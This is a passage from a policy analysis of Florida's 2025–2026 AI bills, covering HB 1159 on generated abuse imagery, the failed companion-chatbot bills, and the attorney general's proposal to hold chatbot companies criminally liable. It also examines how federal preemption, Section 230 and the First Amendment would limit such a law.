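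Uthmeier's proposal would avoid this dispute if it contained no age provisions, though monitoring users for signs of crime raises its own privacy problems.

### Whether Florida needed a new law

*Set the Floor, Not the Ceiling* (Loesel, 2026), from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Tallahassee, discusses the House's "AI week" in December 2025, when committees heard from agencies and businesses that use the technology. It argues instead that Florida does not need sweeping new restrictions because its existing laws already punish harmful results, whatever tool someone used. Florida's 1967 law against using a person's likeness in advertising applies equally to AI-generated images. Lawyers who file invented cases face professional discipline, and doctors remain liable for a bad diagnosis even if software suggested it.

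These examples all involve a person who used AI and can be held responsible for the result. When a child talks to a companion chatbot alone, there is no lawyer or doctor to discipline, so the state has to find a way to hold the company responsible or accept that nobody will be. Uthmeier makes the same point about crimes that users commit with a chatbot's help.

Loesel approved of new AI laws when they were narrow and filled a gap, such as Florida's rules on altered sexual images and political advertisements. A consent rule for companion chatbots might have met that standard if Leek had filed it alone. Leek put it in a bill that also covered data sales, government contracts, schools and celebrities' faces, which gave opponents more to object to.

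Opponents' last argument was that different rules in every state would create a "patchwork" that only large companies could afford to follow. The Miami Herald's *Florida lawmakers return to tackle AI regulation amid pressure from DeSantis* reports that Perez used the same word. Building different parental controls for different states is a real cost, especially for a small company. But Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah had already passed laws requiring companies to disclose when people are dealing with AI, so Florida could not have prevented a patchwork by doing nothing. It could have reduced the cost by copying another state's wording where it was good enough, though a sponsor of Uthmeier's proposal would have less wording to copy.

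## The narrower AI bills of 2026

The House voted 105–0 for House Bill 1159, which tripled the maximum prison term for creating AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The vote came ten days before the AI Bill of Rights died in the House in March 2026. Two smaller bills on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 1344 and House Bill 659, died without a committee hearing.

The House under Perez has, to some extent, been more willing to punish people who misuse AI than to bind the companies that build it. If the whole Legislature shared that reluctance, it would be bad news for Uthmeier, whose proposal is a criminal law aimed at companies. But the Senate doesn't fit this pattern, and other differences between the bills matter more.

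### The 2025 law on images made without consent

The Legislature took a first step in 2025, when it made it a third-degree felony to willfully generate an altered sexual image of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to solicit one. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The House passed the bill 115–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 757* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 October 2025.

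Legislators seem to have had users in mind. Representative Michelle Salzman, a Republican from Cantonment, told a House committee that AI does a lot of good but that "a lot of folks aren't taking responsibility for their actions" (Jax Today, 2025).

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 757* (2025) is less clear about whether it covers apps that undress people in photos. Its definition of "generate" includes offering or agreeing to make an image, which could cover an app that advertises this service. But the law exempts providers of interactive computer services, a federal term that covers most websites and apps. The exemption also mentions carrying other people's messages and content that someone else provided, so a prosecutor could argue that it doesn't protect an app that makes the image itself. The app's lawyers would presumably argue that being an interactive computer service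 is enough to qualify.

### What House Bill 1159 changed

Representative Berny Jacques filed HB 1159 on 7 January 2026. Most of its 87 pages make changes unrelated to AI, replacing the term "child pornography" throughout Florida's statutes and raising the penalties for a range of sexual offences.

The AI part of the Florida House's *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026) concerns "generated child sexual abuse material". This means a computer-made or altered image of a fictitious person engaged in sexual conduct, if a reasonable viewer would believe the person is real and under 18. Images altered to show an identifiable child fall under the older definition of child sexual abuse material, whether or not the offender used AI.

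Intentionally creating a generated image was already a third-degree felony, with a maximum of five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Since 1 July 2026 it has been a second-degree felony, with a maximum of 15 years and $10,000. HB 1159 also added a second-degree felony for transmitting such an image. Knowingly possessing one is still a third-degree felony.

Sergeant Christopher King, a Gainesville detective, told The Alligator (*A new Florida law makes the creation of AI-generated sexual material*, 2026) that police can now bring charges without determining whether an image is based on a real child. That is an advantage, but the new law is only partly responsible for it, since the earlier offence already covered fictitious children.

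The bill cleared three House committees in February, the last by 19–0, and passed the House on 3 March. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 9 March, two months after Jacques filed it. DeSantis signed it in Tampa on 31 March with Uthmeier and Glass beside him, as The Florida Channel's *3/31/26 Signing of HB* (2026) records.

### Whether it reaches the company behind the tool

HB 1159 doesn't mention AI companies, but its offences apply to any "person". Under the general definitions in the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), that word includes corporations where the context permits. The rule in *Losey* doesn't bar prosecuting a corporation here, because a second-degree felony can carry a fine. A prosecutor could in principle charge a company, but would still have to prove the offence.

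Suppose a man in Sarasota asks a California company's image generator for an illegal picture, and the company's filter fails to stop it. He has intentionally created the picture and faces up to 15 years in prison. The company's servers produced it, but no employee intended it or knew about it, so the creation offence probably doesn't cover the company. It would cover a business whose staff built a generator to make such pictures.

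The transmission offence is riskier for the company. Transmitting an image means sending it and causing its delivery over any medium, including the internet, and the company's servers do something very similar when they return the picture to the man's phone. The offence requires only that the sender "knew or reasonably should have known" what it was transmitting, which is close to a negligence standard. It expressly covers senders outside Florida, and unlike the 2025 law, this part of the law has no exemption for computer services.

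A prosecutor could argue that a company that had never tested its filter should have known. The company would reply that the clause requires reason to know about the particular picture. It would probably win, because Florida courts have to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. There is also little sign that anyone wrote the clause with AI companies in mind. The Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026) estimates the bill's cost to the state in prison beds, but a company can't be imprisoned.

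HB 1159 applies mainly to users, though a determined prosecutor might try to use one clause against a company. If convicted, the company would ordinarily face a fine of no more than $10,000 per offence.

The law also leaves a gap for companies that want to help the police. It protects anyone who sends the police a link or other information in good faith to report abuse material, but only from prosecution under a separate section on transmitting the older category of material. The section on generated images has no matching protection for transmission. Uthmeier wants companies to report more, and their lawyers would prefer explicit protection, even though it seems unlikely that a prosecutor would charge a company for reporting a customer.

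### Senate Bill 1344

Senator Colleen Burton, a Republican, filed SB 1344 on the same day Jacques filed HB 1159. Burton's bill covered chatbots whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. That would include the characters on a companion app but probably not ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a general assistant, though people also use it for companionship.

The bill would have required every user of a companion chatbot to have an account and prove their age. On 1 July 2026, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts until their users proved their age. Adults would have lost access that day along with the teenagers the bill was meant to protect.

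A minor's account would have needed a parent's consent and a link to that parent's verified account. The company would also have had to block minors from any chatbot that encouraged sexually explicit conversation. Users of all ages would have seen the same hourly notices as under the AI Bill of Rights.

Under the text published by the Florida Senate, Uthmeier's department could have sought up to $50,000 per violation without having to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The bill gave companies no time to fix mistakes. It was stricter than the AI Bill of Rights on age checks and penalties, though it covered far fewer products. The complaint that Florida was building a "show-your-papers system" would have been a fairer criticism of this bill, although companies could have used an anonymous method of checking ages.

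SB 1344 died in the Commerce and Tourism Committee on 13 March 2026.

### House Bill 659

Christine Hunschofsky, who now leads the House Democrats, filed HB 659 on 4 December 2025. *Florida legislator proposes bill to place 'common-sense guardrails' for AI chatbots* (Bustos, 2025) reports that she was worried about young people who form "deep emotional bonds" with chatbots that then push them toward self-harm. It also cites a Common Sense Media study, which found that more than 70 percent of teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly.

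The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026) would mainly have required chatbot companies to publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm. Companies would have had to detect users who expressed suicidal thoughts, refer them to the 988 crisis line, and stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all. If a girl wrote that she wanted to die, the chatbot would have given her the crisis line's number and then presumably changed the subject. This may be safer than letting a chatbot improvise, but it might also teach her not to mention such thoughts again.

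HB 659 would have required companies to offer age verification. For users they knew to be minors, companies would have had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct. The bill did not require parental consent.

Starting in July 2027, each company would also have had to report every year how often it had referred users to the crisis line. The count alone would have been hard to interpret, because a high number could mean either that many users were in distress or that the company was good at noticing those who were. The report also had to describe the company's protocol, and that description would probably have been more useful to the state.

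Only the attorney general could have enforced HB 659, and he would have had to give a company 30 days to fix a suspected violation before suing. The bill set no special penalty, so the ordinary maximum of $10,000 for a wilful violation would presumably have applied. The Florida Senate's *HB 659* (2026) lists no hearing before the bill died in the Industries & Professional Activities Subcommittee on 13 March 2026.

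Both chatbot bills treated violations as unfair or deceptive trade practices. Neither would have held a company responsible for a user's crime, so a legislator could have supported both and still voted against Uthmeier's proposal.

### Does the Legislature only punish users?

The outcomes of four bills seem at first to support the theory strongly. Two that mainly punish users passed without opposition in consecutive years, while two that would have imposed requirements on companies never got a hearing.

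Criminal cases follow the same pattern. The Florida Attorney General's Office cites a 135-year sentence for a man who possessed abuse material, some of it AI-generated. In October 2026 a Martin County judge gave a man a sentence equal to life in prison for using AI to make such images of children in his neighbourhood (Garcia, 2026, *Florida man receives life sentence for using AI to create child pornography*). But these cases are weak evidence about legislators, because police and prosecutors choose whom to charge, and a user with illegal files on his laptop is much easier to convict than the company that made his software.

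The Senate's record is the strongest evidence against the theory. The Senate twice passed the AI Bill of Rights by huge margins, and that bill imposed more duties on companies than HB 659 did. Both chambers have also been willing to regulate other technology companies. Axios notes that Florida legislators had already tried to rein in social media and pornography sites, and that some companies responded by blocking access statewide. Removing an image from a website is mostly a job for the company that runs the site, and in June 2025 DeSantis signed rules on removing AI-generated explicit content, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis Signs Legislative Package Strengthening Penalties for Child Exploitation* (2025).

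Florida already has a crime that resembles Uthmeier's idea. Since at least 2005, according to the statute as published by the Florida Senate, an operator of an online service has committed a misdemeanour if it knowingly permits a subscriber to use the service for certain sexual offences, such as luring a child. The maximum fine is $2,000. The Legislature was therefore willing to hold a company criminally responsible for its customers' conduct if the company knew about it. A sponsor who wanted a cautious version of Uthmeier's bill could start with that wording and raise the fine.

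### What else could explain the difference

Late filing doesn't explain why some of the bills failed. Burton and Jacques filed on the same day, but only Jacques's bill passed. Hunschofsky filed more than a month before either of them, and her bill did not pass.

The subject matter of HB 1159 explains much of its support. A vote against it would have been very hard to defend in an election year, and no respectable company wants to argue for a right to produce these images. The AI provisions also fitted easily into existing law because legislators only raised the penalty for one offence and added a closely related one. They didn't have to decide what a companion chatbot is or how a company should check a user's age. Chatbots are harder to legislate on because many people use them harmlessly, and some lonely people may be better off for using them.

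SB 1344 probably died in the Senate because of Tom Leek's larger AI Bill of Rights. The Senate sent Burton's bill to Leek's committee, which approved the AI Bill of Rights five days later and had little reason to take up a second bill about the same chatbots. This suggests that senators preferred another way of binding companies, which is close to the opposite of the theory.

The House advanced neither HB 659 nor the larger bill, so the larger bill doesn't account for HB 659's failure. Hunschofsky belonged to the minority party, which is usually a disadvantage, but Alex Rizo is a Republican and his House version of the AI Bill of Rights did no better. Both bills faced a speaker, Perez, who wanted the federal government to make the rules for AI. HB 1159 avoided that conflict because few people would have thought of it as AI regulation. It was titled "Sexual Offenses" and went to committees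 on criminal justice.

HB 1159 also had a Senate companion, which cleared its last committee 18–0 on 2 March. A week later, the Senate substituted the House version for it. SB 1344 and HB 659 dealt with the same subject but imposed different duties, so even supportive leaders would have had to merge them first. Having a matching companion was probably a minor factor, since the AI Bill of Rights had an identical one in the House and still failed.

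There are too few bills to separate these causes completely, but the speaker's position and the subject matter seem to explain more than a general reluctance to bind companies. That is moderately good news for Uthmeier, because Perez is no longer speaker. The subject is still a difficulty, because a bill on every crime that a chatbot might assist would be a criminal bill like HB 1159 but would raise the same arguments over definitions and costs as the chatbot bills.

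A sponsor could avoid most of those arguments with a narrower bill of the kind Glass had in mind, extending HB 1159 to companies that keep selling access to an image generator they know produces abuse material. Legislators have been unanimous on that subject, but the defendant in this bill would be a company. If it stalled too, the theory that legislators protect companies would look much stronger.

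## Federal limits on a Florida law against AI companies

Daniel Perez stopped the AI Bill of Rights partly because he wanted the federal government to lead on AI. Congress still had no comprehensive AI law on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). But a Florida statute based on Uthmeier's plan could conflict with a presidential order, a 1996 law on internet services, and the US Constitution. Perez cited the order, but it would probably matter least of the three in court.

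### What Trump's executive order can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It directs the U.S. attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states on it ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state promises not to enforce such a law.

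The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.

The order's exemption for child safety applies to the law that White House advisers had to draft for Congress, but not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions. The order barred the advisers from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. State criminal law is not on that list, though the order allows for "other topics".

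An executive order can't void a Florida statute because, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way only to the Constitution, treaties and federal law. An order directs the president's officials. It could displace state law only if Congress had given the president power to make rules on the subject, which it has not done for chatbots. The task force would therefore have to persuade a judge that some other federal law already forbids what Florida did. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument since the week Trump signed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

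One argument the order suggests is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pigs were raised in other states. Florida would have a good answer if its law treated local and out-of-state companies alike and applied only to crimes with a real connection to Florida, a limit that a sponsor should write into the bill.

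On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a draft statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. A chatbot company could try to extend this theory to Florida. It might argue that punishing it for a chatbot's accurate explanation of how to get past an alarm would force it to alter a truthful answer. But a chatbot that refuses to help a burglar deceives nobody, and a policy statement does not have the force of a statute.

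The agencies have moved slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January, but the Commerce Department had not published its list by June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

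The order has mostly worked as political pressure. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Florida among the states where the White House pressured Republican allies. Legislators who ignore the order risk a lawsuit and the loss of some grant money, but they can't know how much until the Commerce Department publishes its list.

### The preemption bills in Congress

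Congress can override state law, but it can't simply forbid states to legislate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that Congress must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors, under Supreme Court precedent. At least two attempts in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws failed before Trump signed his order, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

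The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on 20 March 2026, conflicts more directly with Uthmeier's proposal than any other federal proposal does. It asks Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", which closely describes his plan. It would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers, including laws that protect children and prevent fraud. That exception would not cover a crime that only chatbot companies can commit. Florida's manslaughter statute is a general law, although OpenAI would surely say that using it over the university shooting still penalised the company for what a gunman did.

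Just Security argues that sparing only general laws from federal preemption is a problem because chatbot companies deny that those laws apply to them. In pending lawsuits over suicides and violence, the companies say that product liability law doesn't cover chatbots because they are services, and that negligence law doesn't apply because the companies owe no duty of care to users who seek therapy or clinical advice. Uthmeier could cite Just Security's argument in support of a specific law.

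A sponsor could also make the offence depend on the company's own conduct. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, expects a specific duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a crisis protocol, to survive a federal rule like the one the White House wants. Companies could more easily attack a broad duty to keep monitoring users as a penalty for what those users do. On this reasoning, a Florida law would be more likely to survive if it punished a company for continuing to offer a chatbot that the company knew had a serious failure than if it punished the company for the burglary in Ocala.

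The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (House Resolution 9925), is much less threatening to a Florida law. Its sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. A risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Florida State University shooting had eight victims, well below the casualty threshold.

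The bill expressly preserves state laws protecting minors. It also preserves state criminal laws on people who use or deploy AI, provided the state does not impose obligations on developers about how they develop, train, evaluate or release a model. Uthmeier's "practical control" test mentions design and training, so a company like OpenAI, which both builds and deploys its chatbot, would try to rely on that condition. But Florida would need the exception only if its law fell within one of the three preempted areas, and a law about helping burglars mostly would not.

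Incident reporting needs particular care because the definition of an incident includes a "material failure of a safety mitigation", even if it didn't nearly cause a catastrophe. If Florida made it a crime to hide a failed safeguard from the state, the company could argue that the state had created a reporting duty. It would be safer to punish the company for keeping the chatbot available to Floridians without fixing the failure. It would also be safer to limit a court-appointed monitor to the failure that led to the conviction and exclude the company's plans for preventing catastrophes.

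This bill threatens Speaker Garrison's aims more than Uthmeier's. A Florida law on developers losing control of advanced systems would fall largely within the areas that Congress would take over. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets similar laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Her version may have a better chance than the July text because Democrats take control of the US House in January 2027. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

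Other drafts differ a great deal:

- A House discussion draft from June would have banned state rules on the development of AI models for three years. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.
- A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. Unless it made an exception for crimes, this would be a serious problem for Uthmeier.
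- Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill spares generally applicable state laws, although some parts have their own preemption rules, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

Child safety bills have got further. The US House passed a package 267–117 in June, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. A Senate committee has since advanced four rival proposals, which also deal with chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A Florida sponsor who left out age rules would have less reason to worry about the outcome in Congress.

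At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, repeated the industry's case for one national standard and warned that conflicting rules could drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said of a three-year ban that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and wanted states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

### Section 230 and who wrote the answer

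Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone posts a burglary guide on a forum, the forum is generally not liable for it.

Making the penalty criminal would not by itself exempt Florida's law from Section 230, which has an exception for federal criminal law but no general one for state criminal law. States can enforce only laws that are consistent with the section. In 2012 and 2013, federal judges blocked criminal laws in Washington and Tennessee aimed at Backpage, a classified advertising site, partly because of Section 230. Most state attorneys general asked Congress in 2013 to exempt state criminal law. Congress instead added a narrow exception in 2018 for some prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution.

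Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company depends on who provided the chatbot's answer. The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. A company can argue that the user prompted the answer and the model assembled it from other people's writing, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. An opponent can reply that nobody else wrote that answer. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but his remark was not a ruling. Public Knowledge takes the same view in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, while acknowledging that the question is unsettled.

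Companies have had reason to avoid a ruling on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text, because a company that relies on the section risks losing a defence that is more useful untested. Tran wrote in April 2026 that no party had materially raised Section 230 in a case about such text. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme, the company won on ordinary defamation law without raising Section 230.

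Florida seems to have the better argument about a chatbot's own words, because being responsible for them "in part" is enough. The chatbot wrote the plan for the man in Ocala, who gave it only a question and a cover story.

The argument is weaker against companies further removed from the developer. The writing app's maker could say that the developer's model wrote the answer, which would make the developer the other provider. Florida would reply that the app maker helped produce the answer by relaxing the safety settings. The online store neither wrote the answer nor relaxed the settings. Social media companies would have the best defence, because users usually write the posts their systems recommend, although a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech. Section 230 may also limit the old Florida misdemeanour for operators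 who let subscribers use a service to lure children, since subscribers write those messages.

A bill would therefore be safer if it covered only material that the defendant's own system generated, required practical control in every case, and dropped the extension to social media. Blackburn's bill would end Section 230 altogether, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, but Florida legislators can't count on it passing.

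### When advice about a crime loses protection

The First Amendment protects crime novels and usually protects manuals on locks and alarms, but it does not protect a getaway driver whose defense is that he only gave directions. Prosecutors would have to show that a chatbot's answer was more like the driver's directions than like a novel or manual.

Under the best-known test, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if he means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. That test was made for speeches, and a chatbot that explains how an alarm works isn't advocating anything. The rules on speech that forms part of a crime are more useful. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration, but only after narrowing it to intentional solicitation and facilitation of specific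 unlawful acts. The defendant had sold noncitizens a worthless route to citizenship through adult adoption.

A federal appeals court heard a case closer to the Ocala burglary in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A hired killer had followed a published manual for hit men, and the victims' families sued the publisher. The court let the case go to trial, but the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, a concession no chatbot company is likely to make.

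These cases make some of the mental states that Florida could choose much riskier than others:

- **Strict liability** would probably fail if courts treat chatbot answers as speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The justices feared that sellers would stock only books they had inspected. A chatbot company would have the same reason to turn away real crime novelists.
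- **Negligence** is also doubtful. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages. The court held that a state can't convict someone of making threats without proving that he was at least reckless about how others would take his words.
- **Recklessness** was enough in *Counterman*, but that case was about threats. *Hansen* involved help with crimes and relied on intent, so a company would say that recklessness isn't enough here.
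- **Intent** would be the safest in court and, as in the OpenAI investigation, almost useless against a chatbot company.

That leaves recklessness as the most sensible standard to risk, and knowledge as a more cautious one. A defender of the law could argue that the state would be punishing a business decision, such as releasing a chatbot after testers showed that it coached burglars, and not an opinion or idea. The argument is stronger if the bill covers only specific, practical help to a user who has revealed a criminal purpose, and exempts general information.

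Suspending a chatbot throughout Florida because it helped one burglar would also stop millions of lawful conversations. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that shut a newspaper because of what it had already printed. A judge could more safely order the chatbot company to switch off the faulty feature until it was fixed.

### What the Florida court said in Garcia

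All of this depends on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over a 14-year-old's suicide, the company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds, comparing its chatbots' output to music, games and online forums. She refused on 21 May 2025. According to Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by" a large language model are speech. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

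Supporters of Uthmeier's plan could overstate this ruling, because Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage" and could change her mind on a fuller record. According to the Free Speech Center, she also held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. That holding could help a company prosecuted in Florida by letting it argue on behalf of users, such as novelists and shopkeepers, who would lose access to lawful answers.

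Free-speech advocates objected to the decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the judge's "cursory analysis" of the constitutional issues, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got it wrong. They have a point, because people use chatbots to get ideas and information in words, and it would be odd if the state could punish a company for chatbot answers expressing political opinions the state disliked. But the First Amendment can cover a chatbot's answers in general without protecting instructions for a particular burglary.

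According to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, the January 2026 settlement was part of a package that also resolved similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges can follow the ruling if they find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. A Florida bill should therefore be written to survive even if courts treat chatbot output as speech.

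### The rule against vague crimes

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids and to keep officials from enforcing it arbitrarily. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each police officer could decide what that meant. A Florida bill that punished companies whose chatbots "participate" in crime, without defining the word, would give each prosecutor much the same freedom. Courts are also stricter about vagueness when a law restricts speech.

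Uthmeier can fairly answer that a court can't strike down a proposal made at a press conference. The bill could use established terms such as "aids" and "abets". It could also require knowledge or recklessness, which would help because a company that knew what its chatbot was doing can't easily argue that it had no warning.

The sponsor could reduce the risk further by defining participation and listing the crimes the bill covers. A list limited to homicide, child sexual abuse and fraud would cover the murders and scam calls Uthmeier talked about in Tampa, but not the burglary in Ocala.
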